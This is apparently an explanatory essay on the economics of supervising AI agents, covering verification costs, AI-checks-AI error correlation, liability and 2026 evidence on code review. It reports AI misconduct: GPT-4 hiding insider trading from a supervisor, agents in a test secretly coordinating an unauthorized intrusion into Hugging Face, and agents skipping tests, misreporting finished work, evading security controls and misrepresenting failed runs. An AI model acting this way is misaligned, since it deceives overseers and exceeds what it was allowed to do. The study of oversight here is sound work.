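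None of these experiments directly measures whether AI coordination is approaching 1. Kim and colleagues kept total compute fixed, so each agent had less of it as the team grew. Lattimer and colleagues mostly changed how the agents worked together. Imas and colleagues propose a test that would come closer, in which researchers give every copy the same compute and measure how total output changes as they add copies. If a hundred copies produced more than ten times as much as ten, AI workers would have an advantage of scale that people don't have in the model. Ord's range implies that a hundred copies would produce three to five times as much as ten.

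## Why people might still have to manage AI workers

A firm with a thousand employees might have a hundred managers. If it replaces the employees with a thousand copies of a human-level AI, it can arguably replace the managers too, because human-level AI can do any work that a person can do, including management.

Whether the first premise holds depends on which people the AI has to match. Under Cunningham's definition, it can do everything that any person can do, so it can manage as well as the best manager alive. An AI that only matches an average worker might manage badly, because firms try to promote people whose judgement is better than average. The drop-in remote worker starts from a list of tasks, and somebody has to write the list. (Physical ability hardly matters here, since most managing is desk work.)

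The second premise is only partly true. A lawyer might know better than a client how to divide an estate, but only the client can sign the will. Some of a manager's duties are like drafting the will, and others are like signing it:

| Part of a manager's job | Could a capable enough AI do it? | What might keep a person there |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing aims | It can advise, but the choice belongs to the owner | Ownership |
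| Dividing the work | Yes | Ability |
| Solving hard cases | Yes, if it knows more than whoever brings them | Ability |
| Checking results | Yes, if it doesn't share the mistakes it is looking for | Ability and trust |
| Answering for results | No, because it can't be sued or punished | Law |

A restaurant owner may want to close on Sundays even if an AI can prove that this loses money, and being right about the money doesn't entitle the AI to decide. But owners can delegate most decisions, just as shareholders of a large company already leave nearly all of theirs to a chief executive they have never met. People stay in charge of dividing the work only because they are better at it than AI, and if Mollick is right about the newest agents, that won't be true for long.

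### Hard problems that pass upward

Much of a manager's value lies in knowing what to do when the staff don't. Garicano (2000) built a model of the firm on this idea in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*. In the model, workers learn to handle the common, easy problems and pass the rest up to specialists, so only a few people need the rarer knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) quotes Alfred Sloan of General Motors, who wrote in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early empirical studies confirmed many of the main implications of such models.

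In the version that Ide and Talamàs use, every job contains one problem. A worker can solve a share z of all problems and asks a "solver" for help with the rest. Each request takes up a share h of the time that a job takes, so one solver can help

n = 1/(h(1 − z))

workers. If workers can solve 80 percent of problems and a request takes a quarter of the time of a job, a solver can help 20 of them. If the solver can handle 95 percent of problems, the 21 people finish 19 jobs in the time in which they would have finished 17 by working separately.

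Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all know the same amount. Each is a perfect substitute for a person who knows as much, and computing is so plentiful that only human time is scarce. An agent can work alone, work under a human solver, or act as a solver for people who know less. But no firm puts AI in both layers, because an AI solver would know nothing that its AI workers didn't. It couldn't solve any problem they brought to it, so the firm would be paying for 21 agents to get the work of 20.

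In this model, AI can do a manager's job and still be useless as a manager of its own copies. Hiring 21 people is different because one of them would probably know more than the others, whereas 21 copies of an AI all know the same things. Ide and Talamàs say AI differs from immigration and offshoring for the same reason, since those can bring in many people only if the people vary in what they know.

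A human solver can supervise more agents as AI improves, but adds less to each one. Take a person who can solve 95 percent of problems and rents agents at the model's price, which equals what an agent would produce by itself:

| Problems the AI can solve alone | Agents one person can help | Jobs finished | Cost of the agents, in jobs | Left for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 19 | 16 | 3 |
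| 90% | 40 | 38 | 36 | 2 |
| 94% | 67 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the person would earn more by working alone (0.95) than by managing. Someone who could solve every problem would earn 4 in all three cases. The most knowledgeable people therefore keep gaining from better AI until it can solve every problem, at which point they lose.

Everyone else's work depends on how much the AI knows. If it knows about as much as the workers did before AI, it takes over routine work and some of them move up to problem-solving. If it knows as much as the problem-solvers did, the least knowledgeable people bring their problems to it, and some former problem-solvers go back to routine work. In that case AI manages people, at least in the sense that it solves their hard problems. If there were more computing power than work for it to do, everyone who knew less than the AI would be unemployed.

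The result that AI can't usefully manage its own copies is fragile. Ide and Talamàs themselves accept that a weaker AI could stay in use beside a stronger one if it needs much less computing. A firm could then give routine work to the weaker AI and pass hard cases to the stronger one, with no person in either layer. Identical copies can also help each other more than their model allows, as they did in the mathematics experiment by Lattimer and colleagues.

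The model also assumes that anyone who knows less than the AI can solve nothing that the AI can't, which may understate how useful people are. *The Turing Valley* (2024) lets people and AI know different kinds of things. Suppose an AI solves 90 of every 100 problems and a person solves only 60, but those 60 include 8 of the 10 that the AI can't solve. If a firm sends this person only the problems the AI failed to solve, the person solves 80 percent of them, compared with 60 percent of all problems.

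Ide and Talamàs also assume that an agent knows when it is stuck. Real AI systems often give wrong answers with full confidence. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) includes these errors in a similar model. Only someone who knows the subject can spot them, so firms have to keep some of the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. In the model, the number of junior staff per expert first falls and later rises as AI improves.

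The early fall doesn't always mean firms want more experts. When AI takes over juniors' tasks, firms need fewer juniors and about as many experts as before. Xu and colleagues cite a study consistent with this, in which firms that adopted AI cut junior employment by 9 to 10 percent within six quarters and kept their senior staff. When AI instead helps juniors do more, firms hire juniors who know less, and who at first bring the experts more problems.

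### When checking costs more than doing

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that checking will limit the whole economy. Computing keeps making work cheaper, but checking takes human time and experience, which don't get cheaper in the same way. Suppose AI does a task for $5, and a reviewer who earns $60 an hour needs six minutes to check the result, for a total of $11. If the price of AI falls thirteenfold in a year, the rate Epoch AI found, the total drops to about $6.40. Another such year brings it to $6.03, and it can never fall below the $6 cost of the review.

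The six-minute review also limits output, because one person can pass at most ten results an hour, however fast or numerous the agents are. If that person used to need an hour for the task, reviewing AI work raises their output up to tenfold. This is a large but one-time gain, and adding another million agents would not increase it. A manager who reviews the work of ordinary staff faces the same limit but reaches it later. Ten employees who each finish one result an hour keep one reviewer busy, while a single agent that finishes one every minute keeps six busy.

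Checking only some of the results raises the limit and lets errors through. The table assumes that 5 percent of results are wrong and that reviewers notice every error in the results they check.

| Share of results checked | Results per reviewer per hour | Wrong results let through per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 49.5 |

If a good result earns $10 and the agents cost almost nothing, checking one result in ten instead of every result brings in an extra $855 an hour. This is worth doing as long as each missed error costs less than $190. A firm could reasonably check product descriptions this way, but not prescriptions.

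A firm can also estimate how often its agents go wrong by checking a random sample of their results, and this work doesn't grow with output. Checking a thousand results takes 100 hours and is enough to measure a 5 percent error rate to within about 1.4 points either way, whether the agents produced a hundred thousand results or a hundred million. Rare disasters are much harder to find. If one result in a million is ruinous, a thousand checks have only one chance in a thousand of catching one, even though a hundred million results contain about a hundred.

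Catalini and colleagues describe the cost of checking a task with a formula,

cost = w × t/S

Here w is the reviewer's wage, S is the reviewer's experience, and t is the time it takes to find out whether the work is good. A compiler reveals some programming errors in milliseconds, while a venture investment may take years to prove good or bad. A task is safe to hand over if AI does it for less than a person's wage and checking the work costs less than the firm is willing to pay. If AI is cheap but checking costs too much, the task falls into what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms are tempted to use AI without checking its work.

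Some work is much easier to check than to do, such as writing a formal mathematical proof, which a computer can verify. Catalini and colleagues contrast this with making thalidomide, a drug chemists could produce long before anyone could verify its long-term effects.

The paper's theory supports its conclusion less firmly than it appears to. If a machine can do a check reliably, as with a software test, the paper counts the check as ordinary work rather than verification. This makes verification human by definition and leaves open how much of it there will be. The production formula also lacks the limit of ten results an hour. It multiplies the number of agents by the share of tasks that people can afford to check, so doubling the agents doubles the checked work with no extra reviewers. A limit on reviewers' time appears only in a later extension. Clark, in *Import AI 447*, enjoyed the paper's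 ideas but suspected that its economic theory was there more for "the performance of theory" than to support the argument.

Good reviewers may also become scarce. People learn to judge work by doing it themselves, so firms that give all their junior work to AI train fewer future experts. Catalini and colleagues suggest simulated practice as a replacement. They also point out that experts who check AI work create records from which AI can learn to do the checking.

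As AI agents make fewer mistakes, the people reviewing their work can become worse at catching them. If one result in a thousand is wrong, a person who checks ten an hour finds an error once every 100 hours and may stop checking carefully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of decline "oversight saturation". Constant approval requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skill to judge the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people are least prepared for the rare events where their oversight matters most.

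Letting agents work without asking for approval at every step saves firms less supervision than it seems to. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that somebody still has to decide beforehand what the agents may do, then check the result and repair any damage afterwards.

### AI that checks AI

The obvious way around the limit on human time is to have AI check the work. If 5 percent of results are wrong and an AI checker misses a fifth of those errors, 1 percent of all results will be errors that get through. A second checker that also misses a fifth of errors would reduce this to 0.2 percent if its misses were unrelated to the first checker's, but would leave it at 1 percent if it missed exactly the same errors.

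Even different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance, but a model that tends to choose the same wrong answers as another is still a poor checker of its work.

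The problem is worse when a model checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which of six systems had produced each one. A model was more likely to accept an answer it had produced itself. A thousand copies of one model checking each other's work therefore provide much less assurance than a thousand independent inspectors.

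Having a different model review an AI's work can help catch errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7 percent, which still left more than 40 percent undetected. But two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

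A different type of AI may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two kinds of AI judge went wrong in the same places, even when the researchers used each vendor's more advanced version. A firm gets more from checks that fail for different reasons, such as software tests, laboratory experiments and human review. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) treats human oversight as another check whose reliability has to be established, and warns that it can make an unchecked result look as if a person had verified it.

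### Supervising copies instead of staff

Managers of people spend part of their time on problems that AI workers don't have. An employee who wants a promotion may hide a mistake or agree with the boss. Copies of an AI have no careers, and a firm can record everything they do. They are also easier to correct. A manager with a thousand employees may have to correct each of them separately, whereas a firm can fix a fault in an AI system once and update every copy, though every copy has the fault until then.

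AI agents have no careers to advance, but they can still pursue the wrong goals. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), most current agents may behave in ways their users don't want, though they arguably have no hidden agenda. This could change once agents routinely deal with other agents that act for unknown people. Catalini and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, working as a stock trader in a simulation, traded on inside information and hid the real reason from its supervisor, though nobody had told it to deceive.

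Imas and colleagues recount a much larger incident, from cybersecurity tests in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. Across 70,000 messages, they developed false beliefs about how the test would grade them. About 700 agents then took part in an unauthorized intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left plenty of records, but reading the messages at ten seconds each would have taken a person almost five weeks of full-time work. Perfect records help people find out what went wrong, but a supervisor can use them to stop it only if something flags the right message in time.

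### Who answers for a mistake

A careless doctor can lose a licence, and a dishonest accountant can go to prison. An AI system faces no such penalties, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that this is why even perfect AI checking would not be enough. High-stakes work also needs someone who understands the result and accepts responsibility for using it.

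But a company can be liable for a mistake even if no manager looked at the work. A carmaker pays for a faulty brake whether or not anyone inspected it, and it can insure itself against the cost. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete by guaranteeing the work they sell and covering the losses when it fails. Taking responsibility for a million results would then require a lot of money, but people would only need to spend enough time to judge the risk.

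Liability affects how much checking a firm will pay for. Suppose the six-minute check costs $6, finds every error, and 1 percent of results are wrong. The check is worth its price if an error would cost the firm more than $600. If the law makes the firm pay for only a tenth of the harm it causes, the firm will pay for the check only if an error would cause more than $6,000 of harm. A change in the law could therefore create or remove many reviewers' jobs even if AI stayed the same.

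Lawmakers can also require human oversight directly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that oversight is meaningful only if people can monitor agents in real time and override them. This is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed, and it may cost so much that agents are no longer worth using. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the person a firm keeps in the process may see too little, arrive too late or have no authority to stop it. That person can take the blame without making the work any safer.

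A stricter rule would allow AI only to give advice. Ide and Talamàs find that this rule lowers total output, because some computing power goes unused, but makes the least knowledgeable people better off than they would be with AI that works by itself. These people get AI's help with hard problems without competing with it for jobs.

### Fewer managers or more

The strongest case that human management could shrink to ownership assumes AI that can do everything any person can. Strong models would handle the cases that are too hard for cheaper ones, different systems would check the results, and companies would insure the remaining risk. People would choose the aims and review a random sample of the work, which would take about the same number of hours however much the agents produced. Catalini and colleagues imagine firms in which a single director commands a swarm of agents without middle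 managers, though they still expect experts to check the riskiest work. Many savers already own small parts of thousands of companies through their pension funds without managing any of them.

Savers can be passive because auditors, regulators and courts watch the managers for them. If AI did most of that watching too, a slightly wrong goal in one widely used model could affect both the AI workers and the systems watching them, and the owners might have no independent way of finding out.

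One argument that management will grow is that cheap AI agents will give people far more to manage. *Why Should Managers Exist?* (Benny, 2026) retells the historian Alfred Chandler's account of American railroads. Before 1840, most merchants ran their own small firms. Railroad companies then saved money by sharing single tracks, but they had to hire people to keep the trains from colliding. By the 1850s, some managers supervised other managers. Benny thinks a firm where everyone can produce software with AI probably also has more to coordinate. But software can now do much of what those railroad managers did, so the precedent is weaker if AI can coordinate well.

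More people could work as managers even if each agent needed much less supervision. Suppose there are 100 million agents and each manager can direct 100 of them, so a million managers are needed. If the number of agents doubles every year and the number each manager can direct grows by half every year, the number of managers grows by a third each year and reaches about 18 million after ten years. By then each manager directs almost 6,000 agents.

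The number of managers seems more likely to grow at first, while people still have to solve hard cases and check results. Whether a shortage of managers would then slow the economy depends on how many agents each person can direct. If that number stayed at 100, the 170 million people who work in the United States could direct at most 17 billion agents. A workforce of 100 million agents that doubled every year would take more than seven years to reach that limit. If each person could direct only ten agents, the workforce would reach the lower limit in about four years.

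## How much human supervision AI agents need in 2026

How many agents one person can direct depends first on how often the agents produce work that an employer would accept. A manager who has to redo half of each agent's work can't direct a hundred agents. Most of the evidence from 2026 compares agents with competent employees at desk work, especially programming.

### Work that an employer would accept

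In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to automate its own jobs by giving six models 11 tasks from its daily work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

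In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Epoch published in November, Hong (2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for firms that want to use AI to check AI's work.

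An AI that scores 82 percent can still leave a person with more than 18 percent of the work. In the October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models, set their word limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer would have to check the experiment's setup as well as the report to catch the mistake. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours. If a colleague can check and repair an AI's version in three hours, the firm gets more than three reports in the time one used to take, but it gains very little if the colleague has to repeat the analysis to check it.

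Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it. That is a strict test, because managers also send back new employees' drafts and let them try again. The test shows that agents could not work at Epoch unsupervised, but not that an agent is worth less than a new employee who gets the same amount of supervision.

Epoch had also dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Because the test leaves out work that AI already does well enough, its results slightly understate AI's performance.

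### Why the same models can solve famous problems

Models of this generation solved the Navier–Stokes problem but can't write an acceptable research report, partly because their abilities are uneven. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In Epoch's own tasks, models did better when the goal was clearly defined, as in data analysis, than when they had to use judgement.

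Mathematics also needs much less supervision, because a computer can check a formal proof. Suppose an agent finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts. Ten thousand attempts would produce about ten correct proofs, and the proof checker would pick them out, which would be an excellent result for a mathematics project. Agents with the same success rate would be useless to a research firm, because somebody would have to read ten thousand reports to find the ten or so good enough to publish.

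In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. The model often works at the level of an expert but falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. Mollick says these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. They are probably also harder for a supervisor to find.

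### What 88 percent of code changes means

At Google DeepMind, where AI wrote most of the production code by October 2026, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's report that month. The figure doesn't measure how long each person spent, so it doesn't show how much labour AI saved.

Suppose the other 12 percent of changes take no human time. If people spend as long as before on each of the remaining 88 percent, each person can complete only 14 percent more changes. If they spend a tenth as long, because they write a few instructions and the AI does the rest, each person can complete 11 times as many as before. The figure is consistent with either case, but it does show that AI rarely completed a change alone, even at a company with some of the best models and engineers who know them well.

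### Who reviews twice as much code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how human review changed as AI wrote more code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each of them completed. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer completed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90 percent of changes.

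The changes also got bigger, so developers had not reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But AI may not have caused the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with those who did not in the same month, AI use accounted for a rise of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and how much of it came from AI can't be determined from the data.

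The company now had 3.1 times as many changes to review and only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It turned mostly to AI for the extra reviews:

| Share of code changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

People still reviewed more changes than before, roughly 2.4 times as many. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

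After this, the share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught the serious mistakes, or the reviews that people stopped doing may have rarely caught any. Either way, the company got much more code from each hour of human review without an obvious loss of quality.

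But reversals are a crude measure of quality. A fault shows up in this measure only if somebody notices it and undoes the whole change. He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects and any damage that makes the code harder to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than changes overall, and the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from AI. Scientific American reports on studies in which developers who use AI release more software but work longer hours and fix problems after release. He and colleagues also found that work outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent of activity.

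The company was also close to a best case. It put no limit on spending for AI tools, and much of its code was recent. Developers who adopted AI completed 44 percent more changes in projects started since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12 percent, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Managers, many of whom had written little code before, had the largest gain, at 86 percent. People used to giving instructions and judging results may already have the skills to direct agents, although managers also had the most room to improve.

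*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 study, covers more than 2,000 public software projects by AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, and it fell below 30 percent for "fleet operators", a name that suggests developers running many agents. But only about half of these developers' changes got a review in early 2024, before they had agents, so most of the gap between them and other developers predates agents.

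*On Autopilot?* (2026) found much less checking in its sample of open-source projects, where most changes that people made with AI went through without explicit review. Developers who did not own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The opposite was true for work done without AI. A well-written change from a stranger used to be a sign that they understood the project. Reviewers who still rely on that sign may be trusting people who have not understood the code.

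### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed code through to its release. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that take a task and work alone. This is what changed for developers who adopted all of them:

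| | After adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The number of commits rose by 180 percent, but the number of releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and human effort at the next, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. If AI output and human effort start with equal weight at a stage, even unlimited AI output raises that stage's result by only 26 percent.

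Some of the drop has little to do with supervision. The steepest fall in the table, from 17.3 times as many lines of code to 2.8 times as many commits, comes before anyone else sees the code. It may be partly because AI writes longer programs for the same purpose. A project that publishes an update every month may also put twice as much into each update without releasing more often, in which case the 30 percent figure would understate the gain.

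Customer demand may be another bottleneck. The number of new apps mostly rose in four large app stores, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need time to discover them. If there is no demand for more apps, faster review would not help much.

The two studies of programmers measured different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. He et al. counted code changes at a company that let AI take over much of the reviewing. The number of changes doubled because the company stopped requiring a person to look at each one. Demirer et al. counted finished releases on a public website, which leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use. Together, the studies suggest that the gain from AI depends heavily on whether it also does the steps after writing the code.

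### What goes wrong when people delegate

People supervising AI agents have to notice when an agent doesn't do what it was asked, as well as review its finished work. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026, and found 6,623 reports of such failures. They left out cases in which an agent wasn't good enough to solve a problem. The failures they kept are mostly ones a manager might recognise from employees, such as ignoring an instruction, exceeding the task or claiming to have finished when the work was incomplete.

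One agent said it had updated 15 files when it had updated 14. Another was told to make failing software tests pass and instead marked them to be skipped. The most common complaint, in 15 percent of reports, was that agents kept running without making progress. The next most common were that agents broke an explicit instruction (13 percent) and that they departed from the agreed plan (12 percent).

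These numbers can't show how often agents fail, since nobody knows how many tasks went well, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than a routine success. Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom considered five of the 23 types of failure. Here are some of the results:

| Failure | Share of Reddit reports | Survey participants who had experienced it |
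|---|---|---|
| Giving in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Too much flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Sounding more certain than justified | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Getting around security controls | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passing a check but missing its purpose | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

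Across all 23 types, the two columns are almost unrelated. Reddit is useful for finding out what can go wrong, but it is a poor guide to how often it does. The survey is a better guide to frequency, though its figures are rough because each type has only 14 to 17 answers.

Participants thought the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice. If they are right, supervisors mostly catch the less serious ones. But the ratings may overstate the problem, because many came from people who had only imagined the failure, and they judged it more serious and harder to notice than people who had experienced it. The survey may also undercount failures, since nobody can report one they never noticed. One participant in 14 reported that an agent had exposed private information, but the true share may be higher.

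The most common longer-term change users described making after an agent failed was writing better instructions, at 36 percent of such changes. Others restricted what the agent could do without asking, or checked more of its work by hand. One participant, whose agent had made changes nobody asked for, threw the work away and redid it, and now reads the actual changes instead of the agent's summary. That person rated the failure only slightly serious and was still willing to delegate.

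When an agent's work costs a few dollars, a manager may spend less time throwing it away and starting again than explaining what was wrong. A manager could hardly do that with an employee's work every week. Agents are therefore easier to supervise than their failure rate suggests, provided that somebody notices the failure before it does harm.

The mix of complaints has changed as agents have improved. Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 percent of reports over the 18 months, while complaints about wasted time and money, and about stopping too early or too late, became more common. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents now follow instructions better, so people give them longer tasks, in which an agent can waste more time and money before anyone checks its work.

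### How many agents one person directs

Evidence on how many agents one person directs is mostly indirect. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that using GPT-5 for a software task that takes an engineer an hour costs $1 to $10. At those prices, the average developer's monthly spending bought 4 to 42 hours of engineering work in July 2025 and 86 to 856 hours in April 2026. A full-time engineer works about 160 hours a month, so by April 2026 the average developer was directing the equivalent of half an engineer to five engineers.

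The lower end is more plausible, because completed changes per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same months. Much of the money may have gone to failed attempts or to reading existing code, and Claude Code's prices may differ from those in Epoch's estimate. A twentyfold rise in nine months is still fast, but the result is far below a hundred agents per person.

People were also delegating more often. According to Mittal and colleagues, Anthropic found that users handed over a task in 27 percent of their interactions with Claude Code in January 2025 and 39 percent in August. The data is old for such a young technology, and it doesn't measure how long the agents then worked alone.

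The video game *Slay the Spire* offers a more recent sign of how well agents work without help, because it requires a long series of decisions, each of which affects later ones. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20 percent of runs, compared with about 85 percent for top human players. Agents can evidently work alone for much longer than they could a year ago, at least when the rules and the goal are fixed, but office work rarely has fixed rules or a fixed goal.

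### Supervising AI that is fully human-level

An AI that could do any desk job as well as a competent employee would pass Epoch's tests by definition, so the low scores of 2026 are little help in predicting how much supervision it would need. They are more useful for judging how far away such an AI is, though even there a steady rise in scores could be misleading. If an agent gets 95 percent of a report right, somebody still has to look for the other 5 percent, and that checking becomes unnecessary only once the agent reliably gets everything right. Scores could therefore rise for years with little effect on supervision, which might then drop suddenly, one task at a time, as it did for Epoch's charts.

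The failures that users report on Reddit might last longer, since Mittal and colleagues left out those caused by a simple lack of ability. Even an excellent employee can misread a vague request or do more than the boss wanted. But the falling share of complaints about ignored instructions suggests that better models help with these failures too.

Firms would still review the work of human-level agents, as they review the work of people. The company in He and colleagues' study had a person look at 89 percent of changes when its engineers still wrote most of the code. Those engineers reviewed each other's work, so a company that hired twice as many engineers also got twice as many reviewers. Human-level agents could also review each other's work, if they were good at finding each other's mistakes. Review would limit the number of agents only if the reviewers had to be human.

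For that case, the most useful figure would be the human time needed for each piece of finished work, at a given level of quality. He and colleagues came close to measuring this, but they recorded how long changes waited for approval, not how long reviewers spent reading them. In an eight-hour day, one person can direct eight agents that each need an hour of attention, or 480 that each need a minute.
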